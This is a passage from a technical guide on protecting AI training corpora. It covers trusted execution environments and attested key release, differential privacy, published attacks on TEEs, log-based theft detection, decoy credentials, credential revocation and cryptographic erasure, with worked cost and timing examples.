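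This strictness makes the system less flexible. Google's engineers can change settings that the program loads at run time, but they can't use a new program on old uploads unless the original policy allowed it. The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and collecting the data takes six days, training has 24 days to finish. The key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

The system also limits how far back a failed run can restart. Suppose a program publishes a version of the model every 10 rounds, with random noise added to protect individuals, and fails during round 206. The system lets it resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. Otherwise the program could publish round 200 again with different noise, and someone who compared the two versions could learn more about the data than from either one alone.

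The new system trained an English-language model in three weeks, compared with two months for the model then in use, with no meaningful change in how fast people typed. For a Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, while the older system had drawn on 8.5 million phones in 38 days. The older system did much of its computing on phones and had to wait for them to become available, so these results don't show how much the TEEs themselves slow training.

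The models were also small, with up to 10 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many. The experiments used as few as 14 machines.

### Approved code that exports data

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If a developer had built the malicious March version of LiteLLM into an approved training program, the measurements would have matched and the key service would have released the keys. The TEE would also have made the theft harder to notice, because the operator's monitoring tools can't inspect what runs inside it.

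Blocking network connections from the TEE removes the easiest way to leak the dataset. But the trained model still has to leave the TEE, and whoever wrote the training code can hide data in it. This is a particular problem when the data and the code belong to different organizations. For example, a hospital may want to rent medical images to a startup without giving it copies, while the startup doesn't want the hospital to read its code.

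Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DLBOX*, designed a system for this case. The hospital checks the attestation and loads its images into a TEE. The startup's code runs in a separate area, where it can request operations on the images but receives only references to the results. DLBox releases the finished model if the training followed these rules:

- Every example goes through the same preparation.
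- The code calculates the model's error in the same way for every example.
- Every example contributes to the model, and nothing else does.

The rules rest on the idea that honest training looks for patterns across a dataset, whereas theft usually requires special treatment for particular examples. To test them, the researchers measured how many of 60,000 small images a dishonest developer could recover from one exported file:

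| What the data's owner enforces | Images recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 |
| The file must have the format of a model | 17,060 |
| The model must also perform well | 2,470 |
| The code must also avoid deliberate memorization | About 3 |
| The DLBox rules | About 0 |

The second and third rows show that owners can miss theft if they inspect only the finished model, because a model that contains thousands of stolen images can still pass an accuracy test.

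Training with DLBox was about 4% slower on average than training outside a TEE. The slowdown averaged about 2% for language models and was highest, at 38%, for a very simple model. The researchers used an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training, and assumed that nobody would attack it. Protecting the GPU as well might change the slowdown.

A developer who already knows part of a record could get around the rules by writing code that ignores every other record. The same code would run on every example, but the model would train on only one. The third rule also forbids some legitimate training methods, such as showing a model expert-written tasks more often than web pages. Hur and colleagues suggest relaxing it to require equal use only within each category.

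### Interactive work with INTCC

Researchers often don't know in advance what code they will run, because they try a setting, look at the result and then try another. Ordinary attestation covers only what the TEE loaded at the start, not commands that someone types later.

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, divide the work between an untrusted controller, where the researcher types commands, and a verified runtime, which carries them out on the data. Each piece of data has one of five sensitivity labels, from raw data to material that is safe to export. When an operation combines inputs, the result gets the strictest of their labels. Only approved functions, such as one that adds noise to an average, can lower a label. The runtime has a single exit, and only data with the lowest label can leave through it.

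In one test, a researcher needed to know how long most documents in a private dataset were. The true 90th percentile length was 1,539 tokens, and INTCC returned 1,556 after adding noise. The researcher would have chosen the same setting with either figure.

Removing sensitive words from text worked less well. The tool found about 95.6% of the places, events and other items it was meant to hide, so it would leave roughly 440 visible in a preview containing 10,000. For medical notes, it would be safer to show researchers noisy statistics or invented examples than supposedly anonymized text.

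INTCC added about 4.5% to the time needed to fine-tune (further train) a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but only 0.9% with 10,000. Some of the added time is fixed, including about nine seconds to produce a proof that shows the session followed the rules without revealing the researcher's commands. Data analysis took 6% to 17% longer. Bing and colleagues measured these increases against an ordinary TEE, so they don't include the TEE's own overhead.

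INTCC doesn't block covert channels, which carry information through something other than the output, such as how long a command takes. A channel that leaks one bit per second would carry about 10.8 KB a day, which is negligible for a 20 TB dataset, but it would leak a 256-bit key in under five minutes. The runtime should therefore keep keys where the researcher's commands can't use them.

### Models that reveal their training data

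Even non-malicious code can produce a model that reveals some of its training examples. Hur and colleagues argue that no system can prevent this completely, because a useful model has to retain information about its training data. Chen, Dethise and colleagues distinguish the confidentiality of a dataset from the privacy of the people whose data it contains in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024). A TEE can keep the files secret during training, but it does not stop the trained model from later repeating a patient's name.

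The main technical defense is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. The training program caps each person's contribution and adds random noise. In the simplest case, where the program adds normally distributed noise to a single total, one common measure of the privacy loss is:

ρ = Δ² / 2σ²

Here Δ is the most that one person can change the total, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Doubling σ cuts ρ to a quarter, while doubling Δ quadruples it.

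Training repeats this process over many rounds, so privacy also depends on how often each person's data is used. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, Google's older system used some phones' data as many as eight times, while the new system used each phone's data at most three times and spaced the uses further apart. The new system could therefore reach a privacy loss of 0.232 with a noise setting of 5.16. The older system would have needed 9.54, and more noise usually makes a model less accurate.

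An owner using differential privacy has to decide whether to limit the contribution of each record or each person. If one patient appears in 50 notes, a guarantee that covers each note separately gives that patient much weaker protection. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts that many people share, so it may not stop a competitor from learning the general method behind a set of expert-written tasks. For that kind of data, the owner has to restrict access to the model itself.

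### GPUs and training across many machines

A TEE on the main processor can't protect data in the memory of an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory, but the key service then has to check evidence from both the main processor and the GPU before it releases a key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) covers the H100's generation, Hopper, and the next one, Blackwell.

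Avoiding GPUs is rarely practical for large models. Li and colleagues found that a protected NVIDIA H20 GPU generated text 36.6 times as fast as a TEE on the main processor running the same 8-billion-parameter model. Other AI chips may not offer this protection. Google's TPUs did not yet support it, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1. A developer who trains on several kinds of chip might have to use only one kind for the most sensitive data.

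Large training runs also need a way to verify many machines. In Google's system, the key service checks one main TEE, which then checks each worker and sets up an encrypted connection to it. Connections between workers in an ordinary training run need encryption too, because the workers exchange gradients (the calculated adjustments to a model), and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from these gradients.

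Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, according to *IOValve* (2025), a proposal for stopping untrusted code from exporting data during large-scale processing. If each server held eight GPUs, each cluster would have 3,072 servers. If 1% of those, about 31, failed attestation after a firmware update, the developer would have to run without them or wait for repairs, because giving them keys anyway would defeat the purpose of attestation.

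Each server should still receive only the keys for its own shards. If the 3,072 servers divided the 400 TB corpus equally, one compromised server would expose about 130 GB in one pass through the data. Forough and colleagues list the overhead of protected GPUs at the scale of large language models as an open problem, so a developer should measure it on a small cluster first.

### Attacks that need physical access

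In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device costs less than $1,000 and records the encrypted data that passes between them. The researchers used it to extract keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025), including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

A stolen attestation key does more harm than a stolen data key, because the thief can sign false reports that would get a key service to send data keys to an unprotected machine. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection, so that AI jobs could run outside any TEE while appearing to run inside one.

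*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reported a different attack. The attacker needs control of the server's ordinary software and one brief visit to install a device whose parts cost $159. The server's memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that the data is current, a property called freshness. The attacker can therefore make the server keep using old data as if it were new.

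On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine the measurements of a trusted one. The processor then put a valid signature on a report containing those false measurements. A key service that followed all eight steps above would have sent its keys to the attacker. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers also read another virtual machine's private memory, but only in TDX's default mode. TDX's optional stronger mode does not prevent the forged attestation.

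The chipmakers don't promise to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA also acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

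This is a serious limit, because cloud customers often buy TEEs to protect their data from the provider, which has physical access to every server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker might reach a machine. TEEs remain useful against an administrator who works remotely or an intruder who has taken over the provider's software. They are not enough on their own for an owner who fears someone with access to the building.

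### Attacks through software and the network

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can forge attestation reports and read and change memory that AMD SEV-SNP is supposed to protect. *SKYFALL* reports another way for privileged software to recover data from SEV-SNP machines, a vulnerability AMD has registered as CVE-2026-40671. Both attacks defeat the guarantee that matters most here, that the operator's software can't read the data.

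The connection that carries the key can also be attacked. Some products combine attestation with the TLS handshake, but the evidence shows only that a genuine TEE exists, not that it is the machine at the other end. An attacker who has the TEE's temporary TLS key can divert the connection to a different machine, which the client then accepts as the verified TEE.

According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The company Trail of Bits had missed the problem in an extensive security review of Meta's system, according to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. Cocos AI's own *TLS and TEEs* lists its platform for processing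 data in TEEs among the vulnerable products.

To get the temporary key from Cocos AI's software, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*. Someone who can carry out an attack like TEE.fail might be able to get the key.

One of the vulnerable combinations in Sardar (2026) uses a challenge and the server's public key, much like the eight steps above. Li and colleagues' system also uses both, plus a session identifier and other details, but it isn't clear whether those additions would prevent a diversion.

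*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends verifying the TEE before giving it secrets, instead of attesting during the TLS exchange. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells a product that works this way, so a customer should ask for an independent analysis of it.

### Reducing the risk from these attacks

No single setting blocks all of these attacks, but an owner can make them harder or limit what they expose:

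| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only up-to-date firmware | Software flaws that the chipmaker has fixed | TEE.fail and DDRop, which worked on up-to-date machines |
| Accept reports only from a list of known processors | An attestation key stolen from some other machine | Tampering with a machine on the list |
| Use TDX's stronger memory mode | DDRop's reading of other virtual machines | DDRop's forged attestation |
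| Keep the role, network and time rules | Forged reports from outside the training network | An attacker already inside it |
| Inspect servers and control who enters the building | Devices on the memory bus | Attacks through software |

The list of known processors is especially useful against TEE.fail, because an attacker could otherwise buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request decryption keys from anywhere. The owner needs the provider's help to compile the list and must update it whenever the provider replaces a machine. The owner should keep the ordinary rules on role and network after adding attestation, because they make a forged report much less useful to an attacker.

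### When attested key release is worth its cost

The method is most valuable when the data's owner doesn't control the machine or the training code. A hospital that sends images to a startup's cloud account has no other good way to check what happens to them. A developer that trains on its own servers in its own building gains less, because it both owns the data and operates the machines. It may still want attestation to stop its engineers from altering approved jobs.

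The extra computing time may be a small part of the cost. Fine-tuning on eight GPUs for three days at $3 per GPU-hour costs $1,728, so a 4% slowdown adds about $69. For 10,000 GPUs over 30 days, the same slowdown adds $864,000, though a percentage measured on one server may not hold at that scale.

Maintenance takes more work because every change to the training software produces new measurements. A team that releases two versions a week must review and approve about 104 sets of measurements a year, and a late approval would stop the job. If reviewers start approving them without looking, jobs will pass attestation even though nobody has checked their code.

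A developer can often run only the most sensitive step in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Suppose medical notes make up 8 TB of a 400 TB corpus. The developer could decrypt them only inside a TEE, where software removes names and other personal details, and then train on the cleaned notes using ordinary machines. Cleaning software changes less often than experimental training code and may not need GPUs. The cleaned notes would still need protection, because the software will miss some names.

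## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

Narrow grants and attested machines leave fewer ways to misuse a decryption right, but a thief who finds a way looks like a permitted user. The owner then has to spot the misuse in its records and stop it while most of the corpus is still safe, and may have little time to do so. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, which summarizes a 2026 incident response report, the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 took 72 minutes to reach data theft, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

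### Which records to keep

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Key use | Which role had a data key decrypted, when and under which label | Reads that use a data key someone already has |
| File reads | Which shards a role downloaded, and from what address | Copies on local disks, and what happened to a shard after the download |
| Policy changes | New permissions, new grants and changes to logging | Misuse of a permission that already existed |
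| Role use | Who took on a role, when and from where | Credentials copied from a job that is already running |
| Outbound traffic | How much data left a machine, and for which destination | The contents, and downloads a thief makes directly from the storage service |

A thief who uses stolen credentials on their own server downloads shards straight from the storage service, so the theft appears only in the log of file reads, not in the training network's traffic log. If the thief instead takes over a training machine and copies shards from its cache, the theft may appear only in the traffic log.

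The KMS log is the easiest log to overrate. According to AWS's *Decrypt*, an entry for a decryption includes neither the ciphertext nor the plaintext, so the owner can identify the shard only if the label names it. AWS's sample entry for a file that Amazon S3 decrypts for a caller gives the role and the time its session began, but lists the address as "AWS Internal". The owner has to find the matching entry in the storage log to learn where the request came from. Bucket Keys make the KMS log even less detailed. AWS also notes that an encrypted disk can run for months on a data key cached in the server's hardware without calling the KMS again.

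Someone can also switch the log off. AWS lets customers exclude KMS events from a log to reduce its size, and nobody can recover events that occur during the exclusion. AWS logs the change to the settings, and that entry should alert the security team at once. If an identity in another company's account tries to use the key and AWS refuses, the refusal appears only in that company's log, so the key's owner won't see a partner's account testing which keys it can use.

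### A baseline for each identity

A thief with a stolen training role can read and decrypt the dataset using valid permissions. The theft may still stand out by its timing, origin, volume or destination if the owner knows what is normal for that role. An average across all identities helps little, because reading 2 TB in a day may be routine for a training job but alarming for a researcher who inspects samples.

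Run 118, the job in the policy example, reads a 20 TB archive of 20,000 shards over ten days. If it reads each shard once, it will make about 83 decryption requests an hour. A thief who used the job's role to copy the archive at 10 gigabits per second would make 4,500 an hour, 54 times as many.

A new job has no history to compare with, but its approved request lists the dataset, the network and the dates. The scheduler can calculate the expected number of reads from these. This is also safer than learning the baseline from old logs, which might include a theft already under way.

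Thalassa Cloud's *KMS audit logging* recommends alerts for unusual numbers of decryptions, requests from unexpected accounts and repeated failures. It says any key export needs immediate review. Weak signals are more useful when combined, and Hugging Face detected its July intrusion by using AI models to sort and correlate them.

An attacker who controls run 118's machines could avoid most of these alerts by waiting for the job to decrypt each shard and then copying it, which adds no requests to the KMS or the storage service. The only sign would be about 23 MB per second of traffic to an unfamiliar destination. For training machines, such traffic is therefore a better warning than a high volume of reads.

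### Copying 20 TB in 4.4 hours

If an attacker takes over a machine in the training network and sends the 20,000-gigabyte archive out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the data leaves at 1.25 gigabytes per second. The copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

If someone reviews the logs every morning at 9:00, a theft that starts at 10:00 p.m. will be over by 2:27 a.m., more than six hours before the review. A theft that starts at a random time has an 81% chance of finishing before the next review. Daily reviews are useful for learning what happened, but they will rarely prevent the loss.

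To set a better limit, the owner can start with the largest loss it is willing to accept:

Loss = V + r × t

The total loss is the amount of data that triggers the alert plus whatever is copied after that until access stops. Suppose the owner will accept a loss of 1 TB, which is 5% of the archive, and sets the alert at 100 GB sent outside the training network in any hour. That leaves 900 GB, which takes 12 minutes to send at 10 Gbit/s. The team might allow five minutes for the logs to arrive and trigger the alert, five for a responder to act and two for the cutoff to take effect.

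Few teams can rely on a person to respond within five minutes at 3:00 a.m. Slowing the connection is often easier, because training machines have little reason to send large amounts of data outside their network:

| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to copy 20 TB | Loss with the same alert and a 12-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 4.4 hours | 1 TB |
| 1 gigabit per second | 44 hours | 190 GB |
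| 100 megabits per second | 18.5 days | Up to 20 TB, because 45 GB an hour never triggers the alert |

The limit has to cover every route out of the network. It does not stop a thief from downloading from the storage service with stolen credentials, which is another reason for the bucket to refuse requests from other networks.

The owner therefore needs a second limit to catch slow copying. With a limit of 500 GB a week, it would take about 11 hours to catch a thief on the 100-megabit connection and 18 hours to catch one who spreads the theft over 30 days.

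Small datasets can slip under both limits. A 50 GB collection of expert-written tasks would leave over the 10-gigabit connection in 40 seconds.

### False alarms from normal training

Normal training can look like theft. A job that restarts after a crash may reread thousands of shards, and moving a job to a new cluster changes the origin, speed and destination of its traffic all at once.

Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. If the system checks 200 identities every five minutes, it makes 57,600 checks a day. If normal work crosses a limit in one check out of 10,000, the team gets about six false alarms a day and will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

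Suppose the system wakes a responder only if the data is also going to a new destination, and one false alarm in 100 meets that condition. A false alarm would then wake someone about every 17 days. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because events such as a cluster move set off both signals. A thief who triggers only one signal would not wake anyone, so a single signal should still open a ticket for someone to read during working hours.

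Announcing planned work also helps. If the scheduler shows that a job is restarting, the system can raise that job's read limit for an hour, but it shouldn't relax the rule on destinations.

### Decoy datasets and decoy credentials

A decoy is a file or credential that no legitimate job needs to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys avoid much of the guesswork of setting a baseline for normal activity.

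Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company, which makes monitoring software, caught an intruder. In April 2025, someone exploited a flaw in one of its automated workflows and stole a set of credentials. The intruder then ran a scanner called TruffleHog to see which ones worked. One was a decoy AWS key, and testing it immediately alerted the security team, who contained the intrusion within minutes.

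The company had made some decoy credentials available to all of its code repositories and put others in single repositories. A shared decoy reveals that an intruder is inside, and one in a single repository shows where they got in. The choice of decoy also mattered, because TruffleHog recognizes some free ones and doesn't test them.

The owner of a training corpus can mix decoy shards in with the real ones. Training jobs should read from a list of approved shards that excludes the decoys, whereas a thief is likely to copy the whole folder. With 19 decoys among 20,000 real shards, a thief who copied files in random order would reach the first decoy after about 1,000 shards on average. That is 1 TB of data, which takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Many copying tools work in alphabetical order, so one decoy should have a name that comes first.

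The owner can also create a small decoy dataset with a tempting name, such as "medical notes, unredacted", and its own wrapping key. Any attempt to open it should raise an alarm, even if the service denies the request.

Decoys still cause some false alarms. Backup jobs and malware scanners read every file, so the owner has to exempt them, but then a thief who takes over an exempt role won't set off the alarm. Several curious employees at Grafana Labs triggered its decoys before the company announced them internally. Telling staff about decoys reduces such accidents but also warns a dishonest insider. One compromise is to tell everyone that decoys exist but tell only a few people where they are.

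### The order of response

When an alert looks real, the team should take these steps in order:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Revoke the identity and its live sessions.
3. Block the network path.
4. Disable the wrapping key, if the earlier steps aren't enough.
5. List what the attacker decrypted.
6. Replace the keys and credentials.

The first step is to save evidence, because attackers may destroy it. The intruder at Grafana Labs deleted their copy of the code and the records of the workflows they had run. But an attacker copying data at 10 gigabits per second takes 75 GB every minute, so saving evidence has to be automatic. Logs should already go to a separate account, and one command should start saving the memory and disks of the affected machines while the responder cuts off access. The saved memory may contain plaintext and data keys, so it needs the same protection as the corpus.

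### Revoking an identity and its live sessions

Changing a password doesn't necessarily end a session that has already started. Temporary AWS credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS checks permissions on each request, so a responder can block credentials already in use by explicitly denying the role all actions, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect. Removing the role's permissions without an explicit deny may not be enough, because a bucket policy can still grant the role access. An explicit deny overrides that policy.

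AWS also has a button that revokes a role's current sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it blocks everyone who assumed the role before the button was clicked or within about 30 seconds afterward. Sessions started later are unaffected, so the responder should first make sure the thief can't assume the role again.

The button stops every job that uses the role. To stop only one session, the responder can deny requests that carry its "source identity", a name attached when the session starts. The name can't change afterward, even if the session takes on a second role. This works only if the scheduler attached a name at the start, which is a good reason to attach one to every job.

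If an employee signs in through AWS's central login service, the responder should end the employee's session before disabling the account, because the console can't end it afterward. AWS's *Revoke user access* adds that a rule denying the employee access should stay in place for at least 12 hours, until any remaining role sessions expire. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests writing such a rule in advance, so that the responder only has to fill in a name.

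Some credentials keep working after their owner deletes them. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports ten trials of deleting a key and then sending three to five requests a second. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's service account keys, which programs are more likely to use for reading stored data, stopped working after about five seconds. Leon advises assuming that deleting an API key takes 30 minutes and watching for use of the key during that time.

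### When to disable the wrapping key

Disabling a wrapping key affects every job that depends on it, so it makes sense mainly when the team can't tell which identities the attacker controls, or when someone has tampered with the key policy. Before disabling the key, the responder should check what else it protects, which should be quick to find in the key inventory.

Disabling a key version may be slower than revoking permission to use the key. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* states that a disabled key version usually remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Removing an identity's permission to use the key takes effect within seconds.

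Disabling the wrapping key also doesn't affect data keys already in use. In an example from AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, a server with an encrypted disk keeps reading and writing after the wrapping key becomes unusable. The disk fails only when someone detaches it and tries to reattach it. An attacker on that server could keep reading cached shards, so the team also has to isolate the machine.

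| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the role and its sessions | New requests to the storage service and KMS | Use of plaintext and data keys already on a machine |
| Isolate the machine | Sending data out from that machine | Use of stolen credentials elsewhere |
| Disable the wrapping key | Decryption of more data keys, once any cached key expires | Use of data keys already decrypted |
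| Block access to the stored files | New downloads | Decryption of ciphertext the thief has copied |
| Re-encrypt the shards | Use of old data keys on the new files | Use of old data keys on old copies |

None of these actions recalls plaintext or disables a copied data key, which works on a computer with no connection to the owner.

### Listing the losses and replacing the keys

The team should list every shard the attacker could have opened, starting with the file-read log and adding the contents of any cache on a compromised machine. If a log is missing for part of the period, the team should assume the attacker read everything the compromised identity could reach.

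AI models can speed up the work of analyzing recorded events, but the team should have one ready on its own machines. Hugging Face first tried commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model to analyze more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

If the attacker copied data keys, the data must be re-encrypted under new keys, but a stolen role under server-side encryption usually doesn't require this. Replacing every credential the attacker could have reached is harder. LiteLLM failed to revoke a key it had already identified, and Grafana Labs missed one in May 2026 when it believed it had replaced them all.

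Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code from a software package ran on the company's build machines on May 11 and leaked credentials. On May 14, an attacker used the one credential that was still valid to start copying the company's repositories. Grafana Labs learned of this 43 hours later, after the attacker had published a ransom demand. After confirming the theft, the company took just under two hours to suspend the credentials it knew about and almost 30 hours to deal with the last one that might have been exposed.

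A checklist would help if each credential had an owner and its item stayed open until someone tried the old credential and the service refused it.

### The cost of halting a training run

Revoking a role can stop a legitimate training run as well as a thief. In the earlier example of 10,000 processors, a four-hour halt costs $120,000. If the run saves its progress every hour, it also loses half an hour of work on average, and restarting takes another half hour. Together these add $30,000, for a total of $150,000.

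If losing the rest of the corpus would cost $10 million, halting the run is worthwhile when the chance of a real theft is above 1.5%. That threshold is low for a single alert, but automatically halting for each of the roughly 21 false alarms a year in the earlier example would cost more than $3 million a year.

The team can often avoid a full halt by denying only the suspicious session or isolating one machine. If the whole run has to stop, the team can avoid most of the lost work by saving the run's progress first, but only after blocking outbound traffic. A responder should have the authority to do this without waiting for a manager, because the team can recover the $150,000 but not leaked plaintext.

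### Cryptographic erasure

An owner can permanently end everyone's access to a dataset, including its own, through cryptographic erasure, which means destroying every copy of the key so that only unreadable ciphertext remains. This suits retired datasets, and it can also protect ciphertext that other people hold, such as a former storage provider's backups or files that a thief copied without the key.

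The NSA and its partner agencies list cryptographic erase, which destroys the key needed to decrypt the data, among the ways to wipe drives that held AI data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) sets out the current US guidance, replacing a 2014 version. NIST's July 2025 draft of that document said the method typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the storage. It may also be the only practical choice in the cloud, because customers can't reach the physical disks.

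The method fails in any of these cases:

- **A copy of the wrapping key survives.** It could be in a backup, or with a company that holds spare keys. If the owner split the key so that any three of five pieces rebuild it, at least three pieces must be destroyed, including every copy of them.
- **Someone kept the data keys.** They no longer need the wrapping key.
- **A second wrapping key protects the same data keys or a copy of the data.** Backups often have their own key.
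- **Plaintext exists somewhere.** It might be in a cache, a notebook or a supplier's files. NIST's draft also rules out the method for storage that held sensitive data before anyone turned encryption on, unless someone properly erased that data first.
- **The encryption was weak.** Destroying a key doesn't help if an attacker can guess it, exploit a repeated nonce or later break the method that protected it.

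The draft warns against relying on the method when copies of the key exist outside the storage device, unless the organization is confident about how it stored and managed them. A corpus protected by a KMS normally has such copies. According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

Cloud providers also delay destroying keys to protect customers from mistakes. AWS waits 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can use the key but someone can cancel the deletion, according to ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key*. Google Cloud waits 30 days by default, and customers can choose between 24 hours and 120 days for most keys, but only when they create the key. If a news archive's license requires deletion by June 30, an owner with a 30-day wait has to schedule the key's deletion by May 31 and do without the archive in June.

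Before scheduling a key for deletion, the owner should disable it for a while and see what stops working. A disk that is already attached won't fail until its machine restarts, so the test should include restarting the machines that might depend on the key.

### Rehearsing the response

A rehearsal shows whether the team can do all this in the planned time. Grafana Labs recommends triggering a few decoys in a safe environment to confirm that the alerts arrive, and writing down the steps for future responders. A fuller rehearsal needs a harmless dataset with the same kinds of keys, roles and logs as the real one. A tester acts as the thief and uses a stolen role to copy shards at full speed.

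The responders shouldn't know exactly when a rehearsal will start. At least one should start on a weekend, since the Hugging Face intruder expanded their access over a weekend and Grafana Labs learned of its ransom demand on a Saturday. The tester should also hide an extra working credential somewhere the attacker could have found it, to see whether the team misses it.

For the 20 TB example, a pass would mean meeting all of these targets:

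| What to measure | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Alert | Reaches a responder within 5 minutes of the 100 GB limit |
| Access | The tester's last successful request comes within 12 minutes of the limit |
| Loss | The tester has no more than 1 TB |
| Evidence | The team saved the logs and the machine's memory before cleaning up |
| List of losses | Includes every shard on the tester's own list |
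| Credentials | Every stolen credential fails, including the hidden one |
| Other work | Jobs that use other roles keep running |
| Recovery | The interrupted job resumes from its saved progress and reads data under the new keys |

The tester should treat access as lasting until the last successful request. In Leon's trials, 79% of requests still succeeded one minute after deletion in one case, and only 5% in another. A tester who stopped at the first refusal could record a pass while the key still worked. It is safer to keep sending requests from several regions for at least 30 minutes, and to try starting a new session as well.

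If the team misses a target, it should fix the cause and repeat the rehearsal. For example, if access ends after 20 minutes instead of 12, the tester would have 1.6 TB at 10 gigabits per second. The team could automate the revocation, or it could cut the outbound limit to 1 gigabit per second, which would reduce the loss to 250 GB even with the same delay.
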